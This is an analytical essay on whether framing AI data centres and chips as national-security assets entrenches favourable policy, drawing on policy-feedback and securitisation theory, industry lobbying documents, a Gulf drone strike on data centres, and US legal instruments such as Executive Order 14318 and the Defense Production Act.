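# Does treating AI computing infrastructure as a national-security asset lock in the policies that favour it?

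## What would it mean for AI infrastructure policy to be locked in?

AI infrastructure consists of the chips that train and run AI models, the data centres that house the chips, and the power plants, grid connections and land that the data centres need. Governments increasingly describe all of it as a strategic asset, and for that reason they have eased permits, released public land, invoked emergency powers and restricted the export of advanced chips. A later government could drop some of these measures by signing an order. Others may create contracts, buildings and organised interests that outlast them, and it is hard to tell in advance which measures will do so.

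### Compute, data centres and regulatory accommodation

Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models, and the word also covers the specialised chips that supply it. Training sets a model's internal parameters by processing very large amounts of data, and running the trained model produces its answers. Both stages need enormous numbers of simple calculations done at the same time, so the industry relies on graphics processing units and similar chips. An AI data centre is a building or campus that houses thousands of these chips, links them with fast networks and keeps them powered and cooled. Engineers usually give its size in megawatts because the electricity supply limits how many chips it can run.

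Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, put 2026 spending on computing clusters by the biggest US technology companies at about $670 billion, or about 2 percent of US GDP. A single site, OpenAI's Stargate data centre at Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025 and by December was running an estimated 100,000 of them, with more than 200 megawatts of computing capacity.

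Regulatory accommodation is any exemption, faster permit, subsidy, tax relief, land grant or emergency power that makes AI infrastructure easier to build. Examples include a state's waiver of sales tax on servers and a president's order that opens federal land to developers. Export controls, which require a government licence to send chips to certain countries or users, are not accommodation because they limit what the industry may sell. But governments defend them with much the same security argument, so the question of whether they can be reversed arises too.

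Faster permitting may be worth the most of these favours, though it looks like the mildest. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in the United States, worth roughly $10 billion over a twelve-year working life. A one-year delay cost about $550 million, while losing typical state tax incentives cost $338 million. The model draws mainly on public data and they call their conclusions tentative, so the ranking deserves more trust than the dollar amounts. The ranking matters for lock-in because the favour that appears more valuable is also harder to reverse. Where a state grants tax relief year by year, a later legislature can stop it partway through, but nobody can take back the time a company has already saved through a faster permit. If the model's assumption about working life holds, the data centre that opened early will run for twelve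 years, the length of three presidential terms.

### Lock-in and mere persistence

Lock-in means that a policy or its effects stay in place because the policy was adopted earlier, even when those now in power would not choose it afresh. A policy's age is therefore weak evidence of lock-in. A fast-track permit rule might last twenty years because each new legislature reviews it and supports it. This is persistence rather than lock-in, and people who want governments to follow their voters should not object to it.

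One way to separate the two starts with a comparison between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. Take the chance that a policy is in force at some later time *t* if a government adopted it at the start, and subtract the chance that it is in force at *t* if the government did not:

*L(t)* = P(in force at *t*, given adoption) − P(in force at *t*, given no adoption)

A hypothetical example shows why the second term matters. Suppose a hundred states exempted data centres from sales tax, and ninety still have the exemption ten years later. A hundred similar states voted the exemption down, but eighty-five of them have since passed it. Then *L* is only 0.05. The original vote hardly mattered, even though ninety per cent of the exemptions survived, because pressure for the exemption was so widespread that nearly all the states ended up with it. If only thirty of the states that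 refused had later passed it, *L* would be 0.60, and the first decision would account for most of the exemptions still in force in the first group.

In practice the second term is hard to observe. States that adopt an exemption probably differ from states that refuse it, in land prices or politics, and those differences can produce a gap that adoption did not cause. The cleanest comparisons come from decisions that could easily have gone the other way, such as very close votes. The same subtraction works for a policy's effects, by comparing the probability that a given site hosts a data centre in year *t* with and without the policy.

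A large *L* is not enough for lock-in, because adopting a policy can also make it last by winning people over. Residents who feared a data centre may find that they like the revenue and would gladly approve another. The early decision changed the outcome, but the majority now wants the policy. Lock-in therefore also requires that those in power would not choose the policy afresh, meaning with today's knowledge and preferences but without the commitments that the earlier decision produced. A legislature might refuse to offer a new data centre a twenty-year discount on power yet keep honouring an old one, because cancelling it would leave a utility with a half-used transmission line to pay for. The old discount is then locked in, even though keeping it may be sensible.

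The condition concerns what those in power want, which may differ from what voters want. If elected officials favour a policy that most voters dislike, the problem is poor representation rather than lock-in, and the policy may end at the next election. Observers can tell whether a policy is locked in only when people who dislike it have the power to end it.

### Five things that can become fixed

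"The policy" is also too coarse a unit. At least five things can become fixed, and each has its own way of ending:

- The security argument: the belief among officials and the public that a country's safety depends on its computing capacity. How that belief took hold is a matter of securitisation, the process by which an issue comes to count as a threat to survival.
- The legal instrument: the statute, executive order, regulation or official finding that gives the argument legal force.
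- The responsible institution: the office that carries the policy out, with its staff, budget and procedures.
- The contracts and physical assets: leases, power-supply agreements, buildings, substations and transmission lines.
- The coalition of beneficiaries: the companies, utilities, building trades, landowners and local governments that gain from the policy and have reason to defend it.

An invented case shows how these can diverge. A president declares computing capacity essential to national defence and orders a federal department to lease part of a government site to a data-centre company for thirty years. A new office in the department negotiates the lease. The company builds, the local utility runs a line to the site, and the county starts using the company's payments to help fund its schools. Five years later, a successor who thinks the buildout has gone too far revokes the order.

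From that day the department cannot sign new leases under the order. The existing lease stays in force because it is a contract with its own term, and ending it early would probably mean paying compensation. The servers therefore keep running, and the office keeps a few staff to administer the lease. The county, the utility and the company all write to their members of Congress. The successor may reject the security argument outright while half of Congress keeps making it. A count of revoked orders would show a full reversal here, even though the number of megawatts had not changed.

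The reverse is also possible. If the company had failed in its third year and nobody had taken over the lease, the order would still be in effect and the argument might still be popular, but the site would be empty.

### Path dependence and policy feedback

Political scientists have worked on these problems for decades, mostly in relation to pensions and farm subsidies. E. E. Schattschneider wrote in 1935 that "new policies create a new politics". The research that grew out of this idea is called policy feedback, meaning the effect of a policy on later politics. Paul Pierson's *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993) describes its main kinds. A policy gives people resources and incentives, and it also affects how they understand the political world.

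Feedback is self-reinforcing when a policy creates defenders. After Congress first made pensions for Civil War veterans more generous, the veterans organised to demand still better ones. Feedback is self-undermining when a policy creates opponents. Pierson also gives the example of the regulatory laws that Congress passed in the early 1970s, which applied across many industries at once. Executives who had seen themselves as steelmakers or grocers discovered a common interest, and they founded or revived lobbies such as the Business Roundtable to oppose the laws. One policy can create both defenders and opponents. Help for a data centre, for example, could lead the electricians' union to support the policy and households that blame the site for their power bills to oppose it.

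Pierson's 1993 essay also brought the idea of lock-in into this discussion from economic history. People respond to a policy by buying houses, learning trades or building factories, and those commitments make alternatives harder to adopt later. His strongest example is pensions. In the United States, current workers' contributions had paid for current pensions since 1939. A switch to private savings would have forced one generation to pay twice, for its parents' retirement and for its own, which helps to explain why Ronald Reagan could not restructure the system. Britain had no mature scheme of that type, because Labour and Conservative governments had kept replacing each other's plans, and Margaret Thatcher managed a large shift to private provision. The two governments had similar aims, and the commitments each inherited explain part of the difference in their results. Another part of the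 explanation is that American pensioners were numerous, organised and attached to their pensions.

Path dependence means that early choices make it harder to switch to alternatives later. Many writers use the phrase more loosely, to say that earlier events affect later ones, which is true of nearly everything. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, argued for the narrow meaning and illustrated it with an urn that starts with one red ball and one black ball. Each time a ball is drawn at random, it is returned with another of the same colour. The chance of drawing red equals the share of red balls in the urn. It starts at 1/2, rises to 2/3 if the first draw is red, and reaches 6/7 if the first five draws are all red. Once the urn holds a thousand balls, a single draw changes the share of red by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The share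 therefore settles at a level that depends largely on the early draws.

Four conditions tend to produce this pattern in the real world. Pierson took them from the economist Brian Arthur's work on technology:

- high set-up costs, which reward sticking with what one has already paid for;
- learning, which makes a familiar system cheaper to run;
- coordination, where each user gains when others choose the same thing;
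- expectations that fulfil themselves, because people back the option they think will win.

AI infrastructure seems to meet all four conditions. A substation is expensive and useless elsewhere, permit offices get quicker with practice, suppliers settle near existing sites, and utilities build for the demand they expect. The first condition may apply less strongly than it first appears, however, because computing equipment makes up the large majority of a data centre's capital cost, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Servers wear out or become outdated, and an owner can in principle move them elsewhere. The investment that ties a company to one place, and gives it a reason to defend local policy there, is therefore much smaller than the announced totals.

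Politics also makes policies hard to change. Pierson points out that politicians face the downsides of changing course immediately, while the benefits arrive after they have left office. Some politicians also expect to lose power one day, so they write rules that their rivals will struggle to undo, even if those rules constrain them too. Such rules can serve legitimate purposes. For example, a monarch who gives parliament control over taxes makes it safer for his subjects to invest. A company about to spend billions on a data centre would like a similar promise, so showing that a policy is locked in does not settle whether anyone did wrong.

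The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis raised a harder objection. They argued that there is little point in calling a result a mistake if people chose as well as they could with what they knew, and that forward-looking investors would usually have found a better option if one was available. Pierson replied that the first point matters to someone giving advice but much less to someone explaining how a country got where it is. On the second, he thought that markets might correct some errors, but that politics has no equivalent of a patent or a venture capitalist to reward a legislator whose decision proves right fifteen years later. His reply seems sound for statutes and agencies, but it is weaker for data centres, where private investors carry much of the risk and may abandon a bad site long before any government acts.

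Governments can also change paths. Britain moved to the metric system by ordering everyone to switch together, which would not have happened through the market. Pierson treats this as a modest case because switching was fairly cheap and the hard part was getting everyone to do it at once.

### What would count for and against

The clearest evidence of lock-in would be a government that took office opposed to a policy favouring AI infrastructure, said it would never have adopted the policy and had the legal power to end it, but then kept it or failed to remove its effects. That failure should be traceable to something the policy itself produced, such as a cancellation payment or a new lobby. A similar place that never adopted the policy should still be without it.

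Several findings would count against lock-in. A new government might repeal the measure and see construction stop at little cost. Places that refused the measure might adopt it a few years later anyway, which would bring *L* close to zero. The new government might review the measure and decide that it wants to keep it, or the measure might provoke enough opposition to cause its repeal.

Pierson observed that lock-in often appears as an absence of conflict, because the alternatives have come to seem so implausible that nobody proposes them. But there is also little conflict when people are content with a policy, so he thought that studying lock-in probably requires a comparison with a case where it did not occur. The absence of conflict is even weaker evidence of lock-in while the officials who adopted a policy are still in office, since nobody with power has yet tried to get rid of it.

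If policies that favour data centres do turn out to be locked in, the cause could be the security label, meaning the official finding that something is essential to national security or is critical infrastructure, or it could be the buildings and tax revenue that any large industry would have brought. To isolate the effects of different policy tools, Pierson suggested comparing countries that pursue the same goal by different means, such as supporting farmers' incomes through price supports or direct payments. Here it is more useful to compare places that adopted the same tool for different reasons. If a tax exemption that one state passed to create jobs proves as hard to repeal as the same exemption passed elsewhere in the name of national defence, then the lock-in comes from the exemption itself and not from the security label.

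## How did governments come to treat computing power as a security asset?

States have long guarded power stations and telephone exchanges because ordinary life depends on them. Supporters of treating compute as a security asset go further, arguing that AI will decide which countries are strongest, that AI depends on compute, and that a country should therefore keep as much compute as it can on its own soil or with close allies.

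### The strategic case for domestic compute

The argument starts from scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves by a roughly predictable amount when developers train it with more computation. Egan (2025) wrote in *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, that the compute behind notable training runs doubles about every five and a half months. The largest run at that time, for xAI's Grok 4, took an estimated 6.4 × 10²⁶ calculations on a cluster of 200,000 Nvidia chips. Models also use compute after training, and reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, use more the longer they work. Developers need still more for the experiments that shape the next model. Egan expects a loop in which countries with a lot of compute keep pulling ahead.

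More efficient algorithms work against that loop. According to Egan, better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of capability about every eight months. A rival with one-eighth of the leader's compute could therefore match today's best model after three halvings, or two years, provided that it learns the better algorithms. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the United States hosted almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in 2025 and China 14 percent. At that ratio, a little over five to one, the delay would be about nineteen months. This estimate is rough because it assumes that China's stock of chips stays fixed and that both countries put the same share of their compute into one model. The delay was much shorter when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, a little more than four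 months after o1 came out.

On these figures, compute gives a country a lead of months, perhaps a year or two. Its value depends on what the country could do with it. People who think the first country to build very capable AI will dominate the others for good would justify almost any expense to get that lead, while people who expect AI to spread through the economy as electricity did would spend much less.

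Officials concentrate on compute, rather than on talent or data, partly because they can control it. Anyone can copy an algorithm, but chips are physical objects that come from very few suppliers. Egan put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre AI chips at about 90 percent. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about 90 percent of the most advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them.

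A data centre also stays where its owner built it. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) rates training as the least portable kind of AI work, because thousands of chips must exchange results constantly and so must be together at a site with enough power and cooling. (Cruzes works for Ciena, which sells network equipment, but wrote in a personal capacity.) Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes training as much less dependent on location than answering users, which works better close to them. These descriptions are compatible, because a developer can choose among many countries before it builds a training site but has few options once the site is running.

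Phillips-Robins and colleagues identify four benefits of hosting AI computing power. A state that trains military models at home keeps control of them, and no foreign supplier can cut off its access in a crisis. A host also has more say over safety tests and permitted uses. It is less exposed to interruptions, which matter because nobody can stockpile AI services. And if automation shifts income from wages to company profits, the host can tax some of those profits. The paper compares hosts to the oil producers in OPEC, arguing that even a single-digit share of world compute would give a country leverage if it could credibly threaten to switch that compute off.

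The comparison with oil is limited because oil left in the ground keeps its value, whereas idle chip time is lost. By their own estimate, a new 100-megawatt site earns nearly $200 million a month, which it would lose if left idle. They also concede that a Microsoft data centre in Kenya would remain largely a foreign operation, relying on imported chips and on models that become outdated without updates from abroad. Hosting a data centre gives a government leverage over the operator more than it gives the country an AI industry.

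The American case for faster construction rests on the United States leading China in chips but trailing it in electricity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that China probably made only 1 to 4 percent as many AI chips as the United States in 2025. But China, which generated a third as much electricity as the United States in 2000, generated nearly two and a half times as much in 2024. Export controls target China's chip supply, but its lead in electricity explains why a security argument about chips became an argument about permits, land and grid connections. Even this strong version of the case supports only part of what governments have done. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to gain ground relative to authoritarian states, not a faster buildout overall, and they advise against spending scarce public money on energy subsidies and tax cuts for a lucrative industry.

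Egan treats lock-in as a goal. She recommends that the United States supply its partners with compute just below the most advanced level, partly because a country that builds on American equipment will find it expensive to switch. She cites as a precedent Huawei, the Chinese company whose 5G equipment many countries installed before their governments judged it a risk. Congress authorised another $3 billion in late 2024 to help rural American carriers remove Chinese equipment, and BT estimated its own removal costs at about $646 million over five years. Egan thinks that today's choices will shape the AI ecosystem for decades. That seems right for land and power lines but doubtful for chips, because buyers can change supplier each time they replace them.

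### The attacks on Gulf data centres

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centres, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. Amazon confirmed structural damage, interrupted power and water damage from fire-suppression systems. Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guard had chosen the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Brookings, whose work on the subject has funding from Google's philanthropic arm, notes that data centres are hard to hide and that an attacker can stop a large cluster by hitting its cooling, transformers or generators. Reinforced buildings and air defences are expensive and may fail against a long campaign of cheap drones.

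These strikes show that the physical threat to data centres is real. They are a good reason to keep the most important sites out of war zones, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues use them to argue against relying too heavily on the Gulf. They are much weaker evidence that having more data centres makes a country stronger, and they give no reason to speed up a permit in Ohio. Iran's explanation also suggests a risk in the security argument itself, because the more closely a government ties commercial data centres to its military power, the more reason an enemy has to strike them.

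### Securitisation theory

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde explained how an issue moves from ordinary politics into national defence. As Guo and Zhang summarise the theory in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), security is a status that people give an issue, not an objective condition. People seek that status for an issue by presenting it as a threat to survival and calling for extraordinary measures, and they succeed if the relevant audience accepts the claim. Researchers can therefore study who makes the claim, what they say is in danger, who has to be convinced and what becomes permissible, without deciding whether the threat is real.

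Presidents, officials, company executives and think-tank researchers have presented AI infrastructure as a matter of national security. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that China's progress should worry all Americans. It asked for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. In 2025 the Trump administration opened its AI Action Plan by stating that the United States was in a race for global dominance. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says this view has gone from a sporadic talking point to an institutional position shared by government, the military and industry.

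People who treat computing power as a security asset disagree about what is in danger. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the survival of the free world was at stake. Others worry about losing market share. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes winning militarily from winning economically, and says the economic race is more like securing oil than building nuclear weapons. A government preparing for war would keep its best chips away from rivals and from anyone who might pass them on, while a government seeking commercial dominance would sell them widely. In securitisation theory, only the military argument is clearly a security claim, because losing customers is normal in a market economy.

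The audience for the security claim is divided too, since in a federal country the claim can persuade the national government without persuading the county that issues the building permit. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry and used shared stories about AI to make some kinds of regulation look infeasible or even anti-American. The hearings concerned AI in general rather than data centres, but they show whom legislators were hearing from. Local audiences have been harder to persuade. Polls show that data-centre construction is unpopular, and legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have proposed bills to block it.

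The measures range from faster permits to emergency powers and export controls, and not all of them are extraordinary. States gave tax relief to car factories long before anyone called compute a strategic asset. A federal decision to override local zoning in the name of defence fits securitisation theory much better. Where securitisation has taken place, opponents of a policy must show more than that it costs too much, as they would with an ordinary subsidy. They must also persuade people that the danger has passed or was never so great, usually with less access to the intelligence than the policy's defenders have.

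### What American, European and Chinese texts mean by safety

Guo and Zhang looked at what happens after governments accept AI as a threat. They collected official AI policy texts from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and China's Global AI Governance Initiative, and turned each jurisdiction's texts into a network of words. A window of fifteen words moved through the texts, and a program linked words that appeared in the same window more often than chance would predict. The measure of association was normalised pointwise mutual information:

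NPMI(*x*, *y*) = log [ *p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*)) ] ÷ −log *p*(*x*, *y*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the share of windows that contain word *x*, and *p*(*x*, *y*) is the share that contain both *x* and *y*. The score is 0 if two words appear together only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always appear together. Guo and Zhang also calculated how many other words each term connects to (degree centrality) and how strongly it connects to well-connected terms (eigenvector centrality).

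| Texts | Highest degree centrality | Highest eigenvector centrality | Closest to "safety" (NPMI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | high risk (0.367) | conformity assessment (0.455) | health (0.517) |
| United States | risk (0.388) | education (0.437) | robustness (0.383) |
| China | safety/security (0.286) | generated content (0.484) | stability (0.242) |

They concluded that the EU governs AI as a product that needs certification, the United States as a system whose risks each sector manages, and China as infrastructure that must not disturb social order. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, which makes the two harder to separate.

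The European result looks solid, since "health" appears in 975 windows and shares 715 of them with "safety". The American result is weak because "robustness" appears in only 15 windows, which a single use of the word would produce if the window moves one word at a time. The American texts also include the Biden order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The study covers rules for AI systems, not policy on chips or power. Guo and Zhang argue that the three governments are each governing something different, so they are not competing over a single asset. That may be true of "AI safety" but not of compute, because an Nvidia chip does the same work in Texas as in Guizhou. Their more useful point here is that governments handle a new threat through existing institutions, so a security label may have very different legal consequences in different countries.

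### How companies use the argument

Companies use the security argument to support specific requests. *Build AI in America* (2025), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, begins by calling domestic AI construction a national security and economic imperative. It then asks the government to shorten environmental reviews and to lease Defense and Energy Department land to developers, which would avoid state and local zoning. It also proposes letting officials require utilities to connect projects critical to national security. Anthropic says the executive branch could do what is needed without new powers from Congress.

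The document's central estimate is that American AI will need at least 50 gigawatts of electric capacity by 2028. Anthropic expects a single training run to use a 5-gigawatt data centre by then, and several companies doing the same would need 20 to 25 gigawatts in total. The estimate also draws on outside forecasts, such as RAND's projection of 117 gigawatts worldwide, and on the United States' share of the world's data-centre power use, which is almost half. The 50 gigawatts is therefore largely the amount that would maintain the American share. As an estimate of what continued leadership requires, it gives little indication of how much compute the country's defence requires. The document also contrasts the 400 gigawatts that China added to its grid in a year with several dozen in the United States, but those totals cover power for every purpose.

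OpenAI makes wider use of the same argument. Transformer's May 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* counted more than 30 mentions of China in the company's comments on the AI Action Plan and found that every policy proposal referred to the rivalry with China. OpenAI used that rivalry to argue for faster data-centre construction, more government purchases of AI and looser copyright rules for training data, the least defence-related of the three.

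Nvidia opposes export controls on the grounds that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic's chief executive wants the controls tightened. Two companies can share the goal of winning and still support opposite policies, each in line with its own business.

### Security and growth in other countries

Britain treated data centres as a security matter before it offered them much help. In September 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology designated them critical national infrastructure, alongside energy and water. Its stated reason was to protect them from cyber attacks, IT failures and extreme weather, though it also hoped to reassure investors. The government later introduced AI Growth Zones, which offer data centres discounted electricity and faster planning approval and grid connections, but it presented them mainly as a policy for economic growth.

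Japan's rationale is the most explicitly about security. The Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 lets the cabinet designate products that the population needs to survive or the economy needs to function, and then subsidise their supply. The first list, in December 2022, included semiconductors and cloud software, and the economy ministry has since used the law to help domestic cloud companies pay for AI chips. The law addresses the danger of depending on foreign suppliers, including suppliers in allied countries.

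China's national computing network began in 2022 as a programme called "East Data, West Computing", with eight regional hubs. It moves computing work from the crowded coast to western provinces that have more land and renewable power. The planners' main stated reasons were energy efficiency, regional development and the digital economy, and later guidance listed security as one of several aims. The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning body leading the programme, has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity.

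Of the four countries, India offers the largest incentive for the longest time. Its tax holiday for cloud and data-centre companies runs for about twenty years, well beyond the twelve-year working life that Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume for a data centre. They estimate that an eligible 100-megawatt site could save more than half a billion dollars. India offered the tax holiday chiefly to attract investment and relied less on a security argument than the other three countries did. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but India's shows that a government can bind itself for a long time without invoking national defence.

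### Is there a race with China?

Critics doubt that China is running the race that American officials describe. Transformer points out that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The five-year plan that China released in March 2026 says only that the country will explore ways to develop it. Beijing also hasn't brought the country's compute under central control, which a serious state project to build AGI would probably require. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also found no clear public sign that China was trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They added that Washington had repeatedly loosened its own chip controls, which is odd if it believes it is in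 such a race. These two sources are not fully independent, because Rendall and colleagues rely partly on Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the research behind the Transformer article. Späth (2026) also doubts that there is a race in *The Great AI Game*, which is subtitled "The Race That Isn't One" and was written for a project with a defence ministry.

Critics also question the motives of AI companies that warn of a race with China. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an AGI "Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes the race as valuable to American AI companies because it brings them state support, weakens calls for regulation and makes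 them look too strategically important to fail.

A warning can be both profitable and true. Transformer accepts that some advocates are sincere, and the AI Now Institute acknowledges that the race has cost some companies dearly, since export controls closed a huge market to Nvidia and Oracle. Knowing who funds the work does not settle the matter either. Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, supported Egan's report for CNAS when it was called Open Philanthropy, and it is also Transformer's main funder. A better test of sincerity is whether people support measures that would hurt their own interests. A company that asks only for land, permits and power has given very little evidence of sincerity by that test, although its assessment of China may still be correct.

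The objection mainly weakens the claim that China is sprinting towards AGI. It does less to weaken the narrower claim that the two countries compete for military and economic advantage and that depending on a rival's chips is dangerous. China seems to see that dependence as dangerous too. It has put more than $150 billion into its chip industry since 2014, and DeepSeek's chief executive has said that his company's problem is bans on advanced chips, not money.

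Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if it becomes convinced that the United States is already racing. This makes lock-in harder to judge. If China really did race, a future American government might freely choose the same policies again, so by the strict definition they would not be locked in. But the policies would still have survived because of the earlier decision, which had helped to create the threat that now justified them.

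## What legal powers does a national-security label bring to data centres?

In American law, declaring something vital to national security has no effect by itself. It matters when a statute gives officials a legal power once they make that finding. Since 2025 the Trump administration has used several such statutes to finance power equipment, restrict foreign components and keep old power plants running. These measures mostly concern the electricity that data centres need. The main order written for data centres themselves hardly depends on a security finding.

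### The July 2025 permitting order

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies, and it can use only the powers that the Constitution or a statute already gives the president. President Trump signed Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), on 23 July 2025. It revoked an order on AI infrastructure that President Biden had signed six months earlier.

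The benefits go to "qualifying projects", which can be data centres or the things they depend on, such as transmission lines, gas turbines and chip factories. A project qualifies if it meets any one of four tests:

- its sponsor has committed at least $500 million;
- it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand;
- it "protects national security";
- the Secretary of Defense, the Interior, Commerce or Energy designates it.

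The order defines a data-centre project as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI. Every such data centre therefore passes the test on electricity demand, and its owner doesn't have to show that it serves the country's defence. The security test could matter for a smaller component project, such as a substation, but a secretary could designate that project anyway, because the order sets no criteria for designation. The security language in the opening paragraph explains Trump's motives and has no legal function.

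A qualifying project can get an easier environmental review. The National Environmental Policy Act makes federal agencies study the effects of a major federal action before they take it. Trump told agencies to list their existing categorical exclusions, the types of action they can approve without a detailed study, and to work with the White House's environmental council on new ones. He also told them to presume that if federal support covers less than half of a project's cost, they do not control the project and the support needs no review. A $4.9 billion federal loan towards a $10 billion campus would fall just below that threshold.

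The order also affects other permits. The Environmental Protection Agency is to develop or modify rules under the clean air, clean water and toxic-substances laws, and to find polluted former industrial sites that developers could reuse. Wildlife officials are to hold one endangered-species consultation covering ten years of common construction work, instead of one for each site. The Interior and Energy Departments are to offer land, and the Defense Department may lease parts of military bases through competition. The Commerce Department is to organise financial support, which could include loans, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy a project's output.

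These instructions bind only federal agencies, so county officials keep their zoning powers and state regulators keep control of retail electricity rates. The order gives companies no right they could enforce in court, and it provides no money, since agencies can spend only what Congress has appropriated. It has no end date, but a later president could revoke it, as Trump revoked Biden's. Any regulation an agency had rewritten by then would stay in force until the agency rewrote it again, normally after a public comment period. Leases already signed would raise separate questions.

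### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in September 1950, early in the Korean War, and modelled it on two statutes that had let the government direct industry during the Second World War. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, says the original act had seven titles. In 1953 Congress let four of them expire, including the powers to requisition property and to set wages and prices, leaving three with very different functions.

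Title I lets the president require companies to perform some contracts before others, and lets him allocate materials, services and facilities. He must first judge this necessary or appropriate for the national defence, or make a separate set of findings about energy supply. For example, an official could make a transformer manufacturer fill an American utility's order before a foreign customer's.

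Under Title III, once the president finds that the country needs something for its defence and that industry will not supply it in time, agencies can buy it, promise to buy it or help to finance new factories. Title VII's general provisions shield companies that obey DPA orders from liability, let competitors cooperate under government-approved agreements, and provide the basis for reviewing foreign investments.

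The act defines national defence much more broadly than military need, to include energy production and the protection of critical infrastructure, so presidents of both parties have been able to use the same definition for different ends. In June 2022 Biden made a finding about transformers and grid components. The White House's *Memorandum on Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303* (2022) justified it by citing the needs of "the clean energy economy". Four years later Trump made a finding about much of the same equipment and, on the same day, another about coal.

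Most of the DPA has always had a sunset clause, and Congress has renewed the act at least 53 times. It has also let the act lapse at least twice in the past forty years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025. After the second lapse, Congress revived the powers until 30 January 2026, then extended them to 30 September in the annual defence bill. On 2 September 2026, Trump signed a temporary spending bill (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026). Section 2004 of the bill moved the DPA's expiry to 11 December 2026, which is the current expiry date.

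Some legislators want the Defense Production Act to run for longer. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, from the Congressional Research Service, describes a bill that would extend it by five years. Palmer's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed in June, would extend it to 30 September 2031.

Congress has renewed the Defense Production Act (DPA) more than fifty times. Those renewals suggest persistence rather than lock-in, because Congress had to choose the act again each time. But the latest extensions are weak evidence of support for the act itself, because a senator who wanted the DPA to end in September 2026 would have had to vote against a bill that kept the whole government funded.

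A lapse would also leave some powers in place. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains that agencies could not issue new contracts with priority status or add that status to existing ones. They could still carry out priority contracts already awarded, and arguably place new orders under some of them. A few provisions never expire, including the liability shield in section 4557 of title 50 of the US Code, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025).

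### The determinations of April 2026

On 20 April 2026 Trump signed five findings under section 303, the main part of Title III. They cover grid equipment, natural gas, petroleum, coal and baseload power, and large-scale energy infrastructure, but not data centres or chips.

The Federal Register's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (2026) on grid equipment shows the pattern that each determination follows. Trump determined that transformers, transmission lines, circuit breakers and similar goods were essential to the national defence. He found that American industry could not provide them quickly enough without help, and that section 303 was the most practical way to get them. He then waived the statute's requirements for such findings. He could do so on two grounds, the national energy emergency he had declared in January 2025 and his judgement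 that a shortfall would severely impair the country's defence.

Of the findings printed in the Federal Register, only the one on coal includes AI as a reason. Trump found that without coal power the country would lack the steady electricity needed for defence bases, industry and "emerging technologies, such as artificial intelligence". The broadest finding, on large-scale infrastructure, covers engineering, site acquisition, permitting and early finance for energy projects, so the government could use it to fund a power plant beside a data centre. Using it for the servers would be hard to justify, because they consume energy rather than produce it.

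These findings have legal force because the Energy Department could not use Title III without them or a waiver, but they impose no duty on any company. Foley & Lardner's *Defense Production Act Determinations Could Reshape Domestic Energy and Infrastructure Strategy* also notes that DPA support does not automatically displace other laws, and that the findings' significance depends on the funding behind them.

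That money was uncertain in the spring. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play* identified the remainder of a $1 billion appropriation from 2025, part of which may already have gone to a rare-earths company. The Pentagon had asked for $30.4 billion in DPA funds for the 2027 fiscal year, nearly a hundred times what Congress had provided for 2026. Almost all of the request depended on budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets a Senate majority pass spending without the other party. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, which would close that route to Republicans.

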